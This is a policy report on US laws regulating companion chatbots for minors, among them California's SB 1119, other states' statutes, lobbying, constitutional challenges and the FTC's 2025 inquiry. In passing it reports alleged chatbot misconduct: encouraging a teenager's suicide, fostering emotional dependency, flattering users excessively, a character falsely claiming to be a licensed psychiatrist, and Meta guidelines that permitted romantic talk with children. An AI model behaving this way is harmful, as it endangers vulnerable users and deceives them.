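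Newsom vetoed AB 1064 within hours of signing SB 243, as Newsday reported. He said he supported the vetoed bill's aim but feared it might amount to "a total ban on the use of these products by minors", who needed to learn to use AI. He promised to work with legislators on another bill in 2026.

Newsom's objection to the wording was reasonable, because a developer can make harmful replies very rare but can hardly show that a language model is incapable of them. After the *Garcia* and *Raine* complaints, few companies could have called such replies unforeseeable. Supporters of the bill could answer that a company unable to meet this standard should not offer its chatbot to 13-year-olds. The 1938 drug law took the same approach to new medicines. About two weeks after the veto, Character.AI, one of the best-known companion apps, said it would end open-ended chats for minors, which was roughly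 the ban Newsom had feared.

Child-safety campaigners blamed lobbying for the veto. Common Sense Media described a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Less than a day after the veto, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica for age-verified adults. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan responded in her office's *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025) that the company was putting usage ahead of safety.

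### The ballot measure

Common Sense Media then tried to bypass the governor with a ballot measure, which California voters can pass directly. OpenAI proposed a competing one. On 9 January 2026 the two organisations merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026) describes as a compromise. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the measure would have required age assurance and parental controls, barred advertising targeting children, and prevented chatbots from fostering emotional dependency or simulating romance.

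Other child-safety and technology policy groups objected to the ballot measure and to OpenAI's part in writing it. In March they published an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". Children Now, an advocacy group, said the proposal had "numerous loopholes" and was hard to enforce. California's legislature generally cannot amend a law that voters have passed unless the law itself allows it or the voters agree, so a weak measure might have been difficult to strengthen after another tragedy.

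Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the effort, but Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks used its framework as the starting point for new legislation. Padilla had introduced SB 1119 in February. The Senate passed an early version in May with no votes against, and LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists further amendments on 25 June, 17 August and 28 August. On 31 August the Assembly passed the final version 64 to 4, and the Senate accepted it 39 to 0.

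### How SB 1119 works

SB 1119 keeps the first law's definition of a companion chatbot but no longer lets companies rely on not knowing a user's age. Its final text requires a company either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the main protections for children. Companies will get much of this information through a separate law, AB 1043, which Newsom also signed in October 2025. From 2027, AB 1043 requires operating systems to ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account on a device, then send apps a signal that puts the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The signal does not identify the user. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the law treats a developer who receives the signal as knowing the user's age range.

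The signal may not reach a chatbot that someone opens in a web browser. If it doesn't, the company must reasonably determine that the user is not a minor, under rules that the state's Attorney General proposed in May for social media. These draft rules allow facial age estimation, government identification and cryptographic proofs of age, but not self-declaration. AB 1043, by contrast, asks whoever sets up the device to state an age and does not require proof. A teenager who lies during setup may therefore pass as an adult in an app but face a stricter check in a browser.

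Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company that admits children must assess the risk of four kinds of harm to them:

- foreseeable physical or financial harm;
- severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to "a reasonable child";
- highly offensive intrusions on privacy;
- unlawful discrimination.

The company must describe its methods, cite the public tests and research it consulted, and explain why if it ran no tests of its own. It must then take reasonable measures against the risks it found. This is close to a duty of care, since the company has to look for dangers the legislature did not list and can choose how to reduce them.

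The law is more prescriptive about default settings. Chatbots must not carry information from one conversation into later ones, and push notifications must be off. A child can spend at most an hour in one session and two hours a day across a company's chatbots. Only a parent can change these settings, so they stay in place if no parent has linked an account. The memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds, who can resume stored conversations. For them, a company can apparently leave memory on by default if it has effective controls to stop memory from eroding the chatbot's safeguards.

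Companies must also take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of output. Some closely follow the families' complaints. These include encouraging suicide, expressing romantic interest, claiming to be human, discouraging a child from confiding in an adult, and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. Others concern drugs, disordered eating, unlicensed medical treatment and requests for gifts. The provision on "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" addresses sycophancy, although the law does not specify how much praise is excessive.

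Independent auditors must check whether companies comply. The first audit is due by 1 January 2029 or before a chatbot's first release, whichever is later, and then every two years. A company must commission an audit sooner if it plans a substantial modification that its own assessment shows would increase the risk to children. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. SB 1119 contains two versions of the audit section, one that applies if AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, became law and one that applies if it did not. They differ mainly in how much they specify about auditors' independence and competence.

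The Attorney General will receive a summary of each audit and can ask for the full report only for cause. The public will see a high-level summary. Companies must also let outsiders report incidents to them, and by 2028 the Attorney General must set up a separate system for complaints.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent failure that affected 100,000 children in California could cost a company $500 million. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can sue over breaches of the rules on crisis response, usage reminders and other safeguards, default settings, AI notices and prohibited outputs. Financial harm counts only if it exceeds $1,000, and emotional harm only if it amounts to serious distress. They cannot sue under this law over a missing audit or a poor risk assessment.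 The law leaves other remedies in place, so families can still bring suits like the Raines'.

In the table, "known deaths" marks duties that respond to allegations in the *Garcia*, *Peralta* or *Raine* cases.

| Subject | SB 243 as signed | SB 1119 | What the SB 1119 duty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Extra duties only if the company knows the user is a minor | Determine age or protect everyone as a child | Known deaths and any risk to children |
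| Time | Reminder every three hours | One hour per session and two hours a day by default | Known deaths |
| Memory | No rule | Off by default, with exceptions for ages 16 and 17 | Known deaths |
| Suicide risk | Protocol and referral for all users | Also parental notice or a direct crisis-line link if the threat is imminent | Known deaths |
| Outputs | Measures against sexually explicit material | Measures against fourteen kinds of output | Mostly known deaths |
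| Records | No rule | Keep certain conversations for at least three years | Known deaths |
| Personal data | No rule | Limits on targeted advertising and a ban on selling chat data | Other risks |
| Risk assessment | None | Before release or substantial modification | Any risk to children |
| Audits | None | Every two years | Any risk the law covers |
| Incident reports | Annual count of crisis referrals | Reporting channels to the company and the Attorney General | Any risk to children |
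| Private suits | Anyone injured, for at least $1,000 per violation | Harmed children, for actual damages | Any risk the listed rules cover |

The three "any risk" duties on assessments, audits and incident reports extend SB 1119 beyond the risks raised by Adam's death. A company would have to consider the risk that its chatbot talks children into spending money, for example, even if no family has sued over that. Legislators could also reuse these procedures for other AI products, and the law already lets companies use a similar assessment or audit done under another law.

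SB 1119 is narrower than SB 243 in one respect, though. The older law's crisis protocol protects adults, while nearly everything in the new law protects only people under 18. Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group, asked legislators to extend the bill to all users, but they did not. An adult who becomes dependent on a sycophantic chatbot gets almost no new protection unless the company chooses to treat every user as a child.

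The change from one law to the other also appears to leave a six-month gap. SB 1119 repeals SB 243's three duties to known minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the rules replacing them do not start until 1 July. Between those dates, neither law will require break reminders or specific measures to keep sexually explicit material from minors, although the general crisis protocol will still apply.

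### One conversation under both laws

Suppose a 15-year-old talks to a chatbot app from 7:00 to 10:30 p.m. and tells it at 7:30 that she is having suicidal thoughts.

Under SB 243 in 2026, the company must already have a protocol and must refer her to a crisis service. If it knows she is a minor, it must also remind her at ten o'clock that the chatbot is not human and that she should take a break. The company does not have to give that reminder if she gave a false birth date and it believed her. In either case, it does not have to assess how much danger she is in, tell anyone or end the conversation.

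Under SB 1119, from July 2027, her phone would normally tell the app that she is between 13 and 15. At half past seven, the company must give her a clear referral to a crisis service. If it determines that there is a credible and imminent threat, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to hers, connect her directly to 988 (the national crisis line) or an equivalent service, or do both. It may notify the parent only if this does not put her at risk of serious harm, and it must tell her that it is doing so.

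Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, described the law as requiring companies to alert parents, but a company can choose the crisis line instead. There are reasons to allow this, since some children are in danger at home and others might stop confiding in anyone if they expected a parent to find out. But a company could also choose the crisis line because it is simpler, and the child's parents might learn nothing. If the company notifies the parents, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. It must also keep the conversations, and notify a parent if practicable, if it knows that the child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of them.

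In the meantime, the company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging her to harm herself, telling her to keep the conversation secret or claiming to understand her in a special way. The chatbot can still give her information about bullying or abuse. At eight o'clock the default limit would end the session. The law has no exception for a child in crisis, so the company has to make sure she can still reach help when the chatbot stops replying. The limit would probably have prevented the long evening conversation, but it could also interrupt her at a bad moment.

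### What changed before the final vote

The companies that SB 1119 would regulate helped to negotiate it. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic took part, and that talks were sometimes tense. Forlini also says Anthropic negotiated its way out of the law because the company does not allow users under 18. That overstates the exemption, because a company that excludes children must still determine users' ages and publish how it does so.

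Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI's chief executive tried to speak to the governor in the last week of August, shortly before legislators narrowed families' right to sue. A person familiar with the matter denied that they spoke directly. Nobody has shown that Altman caused the change.

The committee analysis describes the June version of the bill, so it can be used to see what legislators changed later. Bauer-Kahan chairs the committee and co-wrote the bill, so the committee's staff had reason to favour it, but the analysis also sets out the opponents' case in detail. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce said nobody could reliably apply the test of harm to "a reasonable child", because children differ so much. It called annual audits expensive and ineffective, and the definition of "excessively sycophantic" subjective.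 TechNet, another trade association, pointed out that the time limits would apply to a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said these companies would bear disproportionate costs and that the rule on sycophancy might violate the First Amendment.

Many supporters wanted a stricter bill. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked legislators to bar companies from training models on children's conversations or using unpredictable rewards to keep children engaged. The CFT, a teachers' union, wanted a ban on chatbots that simulate friendship with children. The Children's Advocacy Institute and Parent Collective wanted language closer to the vetoed AB 1064.

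Legislators gave the companies much of what they wanted on oversight and penalties. The June version required annual audits and gave the Attorney General every full report, which researchers could study in anonymised form. The final law requires audits every two years, normally gives the Attorney General only summaries, and drops researchers' access. It also drops punitive damages and requires risk assessments before a release or major change instead of every year. The June version required a company to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of signs of substantial risk of any covered harm. The final law requires action only for a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, and makes notifying a parent optional.

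The rules about the chatbots themselves became stricter. Legislators added bans on chatbots expressing romantic interest, claiming a special relationship with users or encouraging users to rely on them for emotional support, although they did not forbid simulated friendship. They also changed the rule on push notifications from off during certain hours to off at all times by default. The final text replaced the abstract definition of sycophancy with the ban on excessive flattery. This is closer to the specific conduct the Chamber wanted the bill to name, but companies and judges will still have to decide when encouragement becomes excessive flattery.

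### What OpenAI's support is worth

OpenAI backed the final bill less than a year after the tech industry had lobbied against AB 1064. Forlini describes the change as part of a wider strategy. In 2025 OpenAI favoured national rules and argued that different state laws would be confusing and burdensome, but in 2026 it began helping to shape state bills. According to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*, OpenAI also supported California bills on independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors and screening against biological threats.

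SB 1119 matched many changes that OpenAI had already made. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, ten days before it wrote to Newsom. In that letter, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the company said its rules already barred romantic engagement with teenagers, encouragement of emotional dependence and claims that ChatGPT was human. A law that required competitors to do the same would burden OpenAI relatively little. The letter lists the provisions that OpenAI supports, including age checks, audits and limits on advertising, but does not mention the default time limits or families' right to sue.

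In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026) stressed the importance of keeping ChatGPT's memory, which she said helped the system recognise worrying patterns and support long-term learning. Memory may do both, but it can also help a chatbot maintain the kind of relationship that worries legislators. The law already lets companies use past information when necessary to protect a child, so safety does not justify leaving the whole feature on. O'Leary also hoped further work during implementation would "improve key provisions", which suggests OpenAI will keep lobbying over the details.

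Its support therefore reflects a bill that is both more workable and weaker. AB 1064 would have required companies to rule out foreseeable misconduct, which they probably could not do. SB 1119 requires reasonable measures, and a court can judge whether a company took them. This standard is more practical, and a company can still be punished for a harmful chatbot. The weaker audit rules are harder to defend on practical grounds, because regulators and researchers could have studied confidential reports without making chatbots less useful to children. Audit rules also matter more over time, since outsiders will need good evidence once the public stops paying attention.

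TechNet had complained that SB 1119 would add overlapping duties before there was any evidence of whether SB 243 worked. There was none, and the first annual reports under SB 243 are not due until July 2027. Those reports will count crisis referrals, which could rise because more children are in distress or because companies detect distress better. SB 1119's audits will examine whether companies have followed the rules and tested their safeguards, but the law does not require anyone to measure whether fewer children harm themselves.

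## How chatbot laws spread through the other states

California enacted Adam's Law too late for most other states to copy it in 2026. Washington, Oregon, Georgia and several others had already passed their own chatbot laws, when the only California law they could copy was SB 243, the milder law of 2025. At least fifteen states now have a chatbot law of some kind. Technology companies helped shape several of these laws, and most have yet to take effect.

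### Counting the laws

The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data policy, lists about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states for the year, up from 98 in 34 states in the spring. It includes only bills that explicitly define or name chatbots, so it leaves out general AI bills that would also affect ChatGPT.

Most of these bills did not advance. An earlier edition of the tracker, Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), lists only 27 of the year's state bills that had passed at least one chamber. Some of the 27 duplicate each other. For example, Washington's SB 5984 appears as inactive, but its provisions match those of HB 2225, which became law.

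California, Maine, New Hampshire, New York and Utah enacted chatbot laws in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). Gluck and Fryc list 11 more laws from 2026. California's SB 1119 and a second New York law, signed in October, bring the 2026 total to at least 13. Other counts are lower because they use a narrower definition. In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) leave out New Hampshire, Maine (whose law only requires disclosure) and Utah (whose law concerns mental-health chatbots).

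Democrats had introduced 53 per cent of the 98 bills in the spring count and Republicans 46 per cent. The laws in Georgia and Nebraska had Republican lead sponsors, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Hawaii, Rhode Island and Washington had Democratic ones. The bills probably drew support from both parties partly because legislators can vote to protect children from chatbots without taking a position on how to regulate AI in general.

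### What Washington, Oregon and Georgia added

Washington enacted HB 2225 in late March 2026, and Oregon enacted SB 1546 on 31 March. Both take effect on 1 January 2027. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) compares them with SB 243 clause by clause. Both laws keep SB 243's core requirements that companies tell users they are talking to AI and refer suicidal users to crisis services, but they also restrict how companies design chatbots to hold a user's attention.

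Washington's law is the most prescriptive of the three. California requires a notice that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person might take it for a human, while Washington requires one at the start of every interaction and again every three hours. Companies in Washington must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, even when a user asks. Their crisis protocols have to cover eating disorders and prevent replies that encourage or explain self-harm. Unlike California and Oregon, Washington does not require chatbots to remind minors to take a break.

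Oregon went further by requiring companies to use clinical best practices to decide how a chatbot will respond if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving the crisis line's details. The rule addresses the weakness that *Raine* exposed in relying on referrals alone. But the law doesn't define the "additional intervention" it requires, so a company might comply by having the chatbot repeat the referral more firmly.

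Georgia, a conservative state, passed a law that is stricter than Washington's and Oregon's in one respect. SB 540, by a Republican state senator, combines Washington's reminder schedule with a duty to estimate users' ages, which neither of the other two states imposed.

| | California SB 243, as signed | Washington HB 2225 | Oregon SB 1546 | Georgia SB 540 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Chatbots able to meet social needs, including by sustaining a relationship | Human-like chatbots able to sustain a relationship | Systems designed to simulate a relationship in specified ways | Human-like chatbots that sustain a relationship |
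| Reminders | Every 3 hours for known minors | Every 3 hours; hourly for minors | Every 3 hours for minors | Every 3 hours; hourly for minors |
| Limits on emotional manipulation | None specific | Yes, including sycophancy | Yes, including rewards for prolonged use | Yes |
| Age | Extra duties if the company knows the user is a minor | Same, or if the chatbot is directed to minors | Extra duties if the company knows or has reason to believe the user is a minor | Company must estimate age if users might reach sexually explicit features |
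| Enforcement | Private suits | Private suits under consumer law | Private suits | Limits on private suits in the March version of the bill |

The differences over age affect what companies must do. Oregon's wording probably requires them to act on hints that a user is a child, which SB 243 let them ignore. Georgia requires them to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age, but only in proportion to the risk that a child will reach features that can produce sexual material. A company whose chatbot lacks such features may therefore have no duty to estimate age, even if children become very attached to the chatbot.

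Connecticut, by contrast, forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, according to Tobey and colleagues. This is close to the standard in AB 1064, which Governor Newsom vetoed because he feared it would amount to a ban. His objection will look stronger if companies withdraw their chatbots from Connecticut's teenagers in 2027, but other states may copy the clause if companies stay and adapt.

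### Which chatbots the laws cover

Oregon's SB 1546 exempts any stand-alone, voice-operated speaker. Washington and California exempt one only if it does not sustain a relationship with the user or give replies likely to provoke an emotional response. A speaker in a teenager's bedroom that remembers what she said last week and asks how she is feeling would therefore need a crisis protocol in Washington, but not under SB 1546 in Oregon.

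The definitions can also decide whether a law covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Washington's and California's definitions depend on what a system can do. Oregon's covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. It resembles the definition in New York's 2025 law. An assistant that remembers a user and discusses his troubles at length, but never raises an emotional subject itself, could fall outside Oregon's definition. Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, so a definition written for purpose-built companions could miss the kind of product involved in one of the best-known cases.

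Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska wrote much wider definitions. Their laws cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation by text, audio or video. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes Idaho's law as closely following Nebraska's, and both take effect on 1 July 2027.

But a wide definition may come with wide exemptions. All twelve laws except Hawaii's exempt chatbots that serve business purposes or other narrow functions. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many bills do not settle what happens when a customer-service chatbot also answers general questions. A shop's chatbot that helps people return shoes probably shouldn't need a suicide protocol, but the case for exempting it is much weaker if it will also talk at length about anything else.

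### Who wrote the text

Consumer and child-safety groups had a model bill ready in January 2026. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) drafted the *People-First Chatbot Bill* to withstand constitutional challenges and borrowed language from existing laws and bills where they could. On Kingdon's theory, a ready-made text like this should do well when a policy window opens, but the technology companies also knew what they wanted.

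Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska that March closely resembled Oregon's, but with changes that favoured companies. All except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, an exemption that could cover Meta's and Google's chatbots. All six limited the terms on which victims could sue, and the most restrictive left enforcement entirely to the state attorney general, whose office may lack the staff for it.

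The bills also limited when a company had to treat someone as a child. In Hawaii, the company needed "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a child. Arizona's extra protections applied only to "an account holder who is a minor", so a child using a chatbot without an account would get none of them.

Georgia's Senate had passed its bill by 6 March, weeks before Oregon's became law, so legislators cannot have copied a finished statute. They may have borrowed from Oregon's draft, or someone may have given several states similar text. Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested wording changes at a hearing in Hawaii. Google did not answer Transformer's questions about its role or the exemptions.

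Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". He also objected to the Hawaii wording, arguing that even this standard could lead companies to adopt age checks that invade users' privacy. He has a point, because companies can only be sure which users are children by learning more about all of them. But the privacy risk doesn't justify exempting a chatbot just because it is part of another service.

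Four of the six bills became law, in Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii and Idaho. In September NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that the industry had contributed heavily to drafting many state chatbot bills, and that some of those already enacted would exempt most of the most popular chatbots. NPR also reported that Cynthia Montoya, the mother of Juliana Peralta, had approached Colorado legislators about making chatbots safer for minors. The campaign group Tech Oversight reported in its newsletter *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill* that parents and advocates considered the Colorado law, HB 1263, "a bill written by Google lobbyists".

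The law is tougher in some respects than that description suggests. It requires companies to estimate users' ages with commercially reasonable methods and to escalate their response when a user is repeatedly or severely in crisis. It also restricts chatbots from posing as doctors, dietitians or lawyers. The effect of these duties will depend on which chatbots Colorado exempts.

Google has a direct stake in such definitions. In March the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who died by suicide, sued the company over his relationship with its Gemini chatbot. Google replied that AI models "are not perfect" and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline. A state law that exempted Gemini would not end a suit like this one, but a family's lawyers could not accuse Google of violating that law.

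Lobbying for uniform rules also had an effect. Jefferson Public Radio (2026) reported in February that TechNet, the trade association that later objected to parts of SB 1119, largely supported Oregon's bill but disliked its more frequent reminders. Legislators then changed the schedule to match other states' laws. Companies can reasonably ask not to follow a different schedule in every state, but when the stricter state loosens its rule to match, the first law passed limits how strict later ones can be.

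Google's support did not guarantee that a bill would become law. Arizona's legislature passed HB 2311, a Republican's bill, but Governor Katie Hobbs, a Democrat, vetoed it. Nebraska's LB 1185 had been in committee since 18 February and was running out of time before the session ended in April, but on 14 April the state enacted a Conversational AI Safety Act through another bill, LB 525. A list of failed bills therefore does not reliably show which ideas legislators have rejected.

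### The First Amendment argument, so far without a test case

No company appears to have challenged a companion chatbot law in court by early December 2026. One likely reason is that technology companies often sue a few weeks before a law starts, as Google, Meta and TikTok did over California's AB 1709. Only the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect by September, and Washington's and Oregon's start on 1 January 2027. Companies may also see little point in suing over laws whose wording they influenced.

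The tech industry has challenged related laws in court. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block Colorado's general law on high-risk AI systems, mainly on First Amendment and equal-protection grounds, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. On 13 November NetChoice sued New York over mental-health warnings on social media. The group's announcement, *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026), accuses the state of forcing websites to act as its mouthpieces.

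The New York case matters for chatbot laws because nearly all of them also require companies to display a notice. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* notes that a court has already blocked a similar social media warning law in Colorado. The chatbot notices are easier to defend because they state a plain fact, that the user is talking to a machine, while scientists still dispute how much social media harms mental health. Courts have generally given states more room to require factual disclosures from businesses. Laws that make companies report how often users express suicidal thoughts raise a separate question, because they require reports about a particular kind of speech.

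FIRE's *Same old playbook, new target* argues that the First Amendment protects both the developer who designs a chatbot and the person who types a prompt, even though software composes the reply. The group objects most strongly to a New York bill, S 5668, which would require every adult to prove their age and would fine companies for "misleading" or "harmful" replies that led to harm. The bill would also shut some companion chatbots for 24 hours after a user expressed thoughts of self-harm. FIRE's objection to the fines is persuasive because officials could use such a rule against any answer they considered false, but its argument is less persuasive against a narrow duty to refer a suicidal user to a crisis line.

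Thayer (2026) makes the opposite case in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He reads *Paxton*, the Texas age-verification ruling, to mean that states can apply the same age limits online that they already apply to shops and services. He also cites Judge Conway's order in *Garcia* and the limits the Supreme Court placed on its 2024 ruling about platforms' feeds. He compares a chatbot to a swimming pool, which its owner must fence because it attracts children.

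Thayer's argument works better for age checks and parental controls than for the rest of these laws. He advises legislators to avoid rules based on content, but states have restricted sexual replies, encouragement of self-harm and, in some cases, flattery. *Paxton* helps the states little here, as with social media, because most of what a chatbot tells a teenager is not sexual. Thayer also stresses that a chatbot is not a public square, but *Brown* protected video games, which are not public squares either. If judges decide that chatbots produce speech, the states will have the most trouble defending their rules on tone and emotion.

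Officials acting against chatbot companies have so far relied mostly on older laws. Kentucky's suit against Character.AI in January was the first by a state over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). It came eight days after the state's new data-privacy act took effect. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot* reports that the attorney general sued under that act as well as consumer-protection and data-breach law.

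Pennsylvania relied on its medical licensing rules. In May the state and its medical board sued Character.AI over "Emilie", a user-created character. According to the law firm Dechert, the complaint alleges that Emilie offered psychiatric assessments, claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave a false licence number. Users had interacted with the character more than 45,000 times.

Gluck and Fryc's tracker does not list Kentucky or Pennsylvania among the states with chatbot laws. It does list Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, but their laws had not taken effect when their attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, mainly for deception. Evidently, a state does not need a chatbot law to sue a chatbot company. The new laws add duties that apply before anyone is hurt, but officials have had little chance to enforce those duties.

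### Laboratory or patchwork

Supporters of state action can point to laws that have grown stricter within a year. New York's 2025 law required little more than notices and a crisis protocol. On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law barring twelve broad categories of unsafe features for minors, including chatbots that pretend to be human. At the signing, she described a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long use of a chatbot. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) reports that companies must offer several ways to check age, including at least one that does not require government ID, and delete the data afterward. Penalties reach $25,000 per violation.

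California and New York, which both acted early, have since tightened their rules. Justine Gluck told LaCasse that the two states' new laws are the most comprehensive so far, but that New York's does not clearly separate ordinary responsiveness from prohibited behaviour. New York left judges to draw that line, as California left them to decide what counts as excessive flattery.

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, expects the same activity to produce a patchwork of state laws. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that usually favours light regulation, she argues that legislators are reusing failed ideas from social media, such as age verification, content restrictions and bans. She expects people to dismiss warning labels without reading them, as they do with cookie banners. She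 does support crisis referrals, parental controls and an optional setting that lets parents mark a device as a child's.

Child-safety campaigners also complain that states are copying weak provisions, but they object to different provisions than Ambrose does. Ambrose wants clear exemptions, so that rules for companion chatbots do not burden general assistants and shopping bots. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, who has campaigned for an alternative to Hawaii's bill, argues that bills like Hawaii's let legislators feel "they fixed the problem" while children remain unprotected. Both can be right about some laws, because a state can burden a harmless shopping assistant with notices and still exempt the chatbot that most of its teenagers use.

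The patchwork reading fits the spring of 2026 better. By June, eleven states had laws that *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) calls "broadly similar", including in their reliance on notices and referrals, as in SB 243. By autumn there was more evidence for the laboratory reading, but only from two large Democratic states that had already legislated once. The range of subjects the laws cover has grown more slowly than the number of laws. Most of the new duties still concern companionship, suicide and sexual content, the subjects of the first lawsuits, although Colorado's rules also cover professional advice. It is not yet known whether the laws will last, because the courts have not ruled and Congress could still override the states.

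These states have been copying one another's laws without results showing whether the laws work. California, Oregon and Washington will all require companies to publish or report the number of crisis referrals they make, which may allow some comparison. But by the time California receives its first reports, most state legislatures will have finished another session with a new round of chatbot bills.

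## The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into companion chatbots

State legislators have written chatbot laws without knowing how often children discuss suicide with chatbots or how well chatbot companies' safeguards work. The companies hold much of this information, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can require them to provide it. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies to do so. By early December 2026 it had published no findings and announced no case based on their answers.

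### The leaked guidelines and the seven orders

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document setting out what the company's chatbots could say. In *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025), the FTC commissioner quoted passages that let a chatbot "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and describe a child "in terms that evidence their attractiveness". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said the passages were mistakes, and it removed them after Reuters asked about them.

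The document was unusual evidence because it recorded what Meta's staff had approved in advance. Twelve days after the report, the Raines sued OpenAI. The commission authorised its study on 10 September and announced it the next day. Meador's statement opens with Adam Raine's death and then turns to Meta's guidelines, so both clearly influenced at least one vote. According to The Washington Times (2025), another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, referred to reports that employees had warned their companies about the risks to young users.

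The commission voted 3 to 0 to issue the orders. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) notes that President Trump had removed the commission's two Democrats earlier that year. The orders went to Alphabet (Google's parent), Character.AI's parent company, OpenAI, Snap, xAI, Meta and its subsidiary Instagram. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave them 45 days to respond.

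The table combines the FTC's summary with details of the orders reported in PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures* and Bitdefender's *FTC Demands Answers from AI ‘Companion’ Makers on Kids’ Safety*.

| Subject | What the companies had to explain or provide |
|---|---|
| Testing | How they check for harm before and after release, including internal studies and A/B tests (which compare versions of a product on different users), and who oversees the research |
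| Monetisation | How they make money from users' engagement |
| Age limits | How they restrict use by children and teenagers, and enforce their own age rules |
| Harms | Sample replies on sensitive topics, statistics on sensitive conversations with minors, and the safeguards they tried for each age group |
| Characters | How they develop and approve them |
| Personal data | How they use or share what people reveal in conversation |
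| Warnings | What they tell users and parents about risks and intended ages |

The answers could be much more useful than the counts of crisis referrals that some states will collect. For example, a company's A/B tests might show whether it knew that a more affectionate chatbot kept teenagers talking longer. Some of the figures now public come from companies with a commercial interest in the issue. Aura, which makes online-safety software for families, told The Washington Times that children's messages to AI companions are often ten times longer than their messages to friends. The FTC could check claims like this against the chatbot companies' records.

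But a company that doesn't know which of its users are minors can't accurately count minors' conversations. It also can't easily find out what happened to a child after a conversation ended. The study may therefore show how common dangerous conversations are and what the companies knew about them, without settling whether chatbots cause suicides.

### What the FTC can do without a new law

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand written reports from companies for a study, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. But the agency cannot use the study to make a company change its chatbot or pay a penalty. It also has to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, so its reports often describe what "some" or "most" companies do without naming them. Parents reading such a report might not learn which chatbot performed badly.

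When the FTC acts against a particular company, it usually relies on Section 5 of the same Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. As with the states' deception claims against Meta, the FTC would not have to show that the product had injured anyone to prove deception.

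Unfairness is harder to prove. The agency has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A case about a chatbot's emotional influence would reopen the dispute over whether the chatbot caused the harm, and the company would cite the teenagers who found the chatbot helpful.

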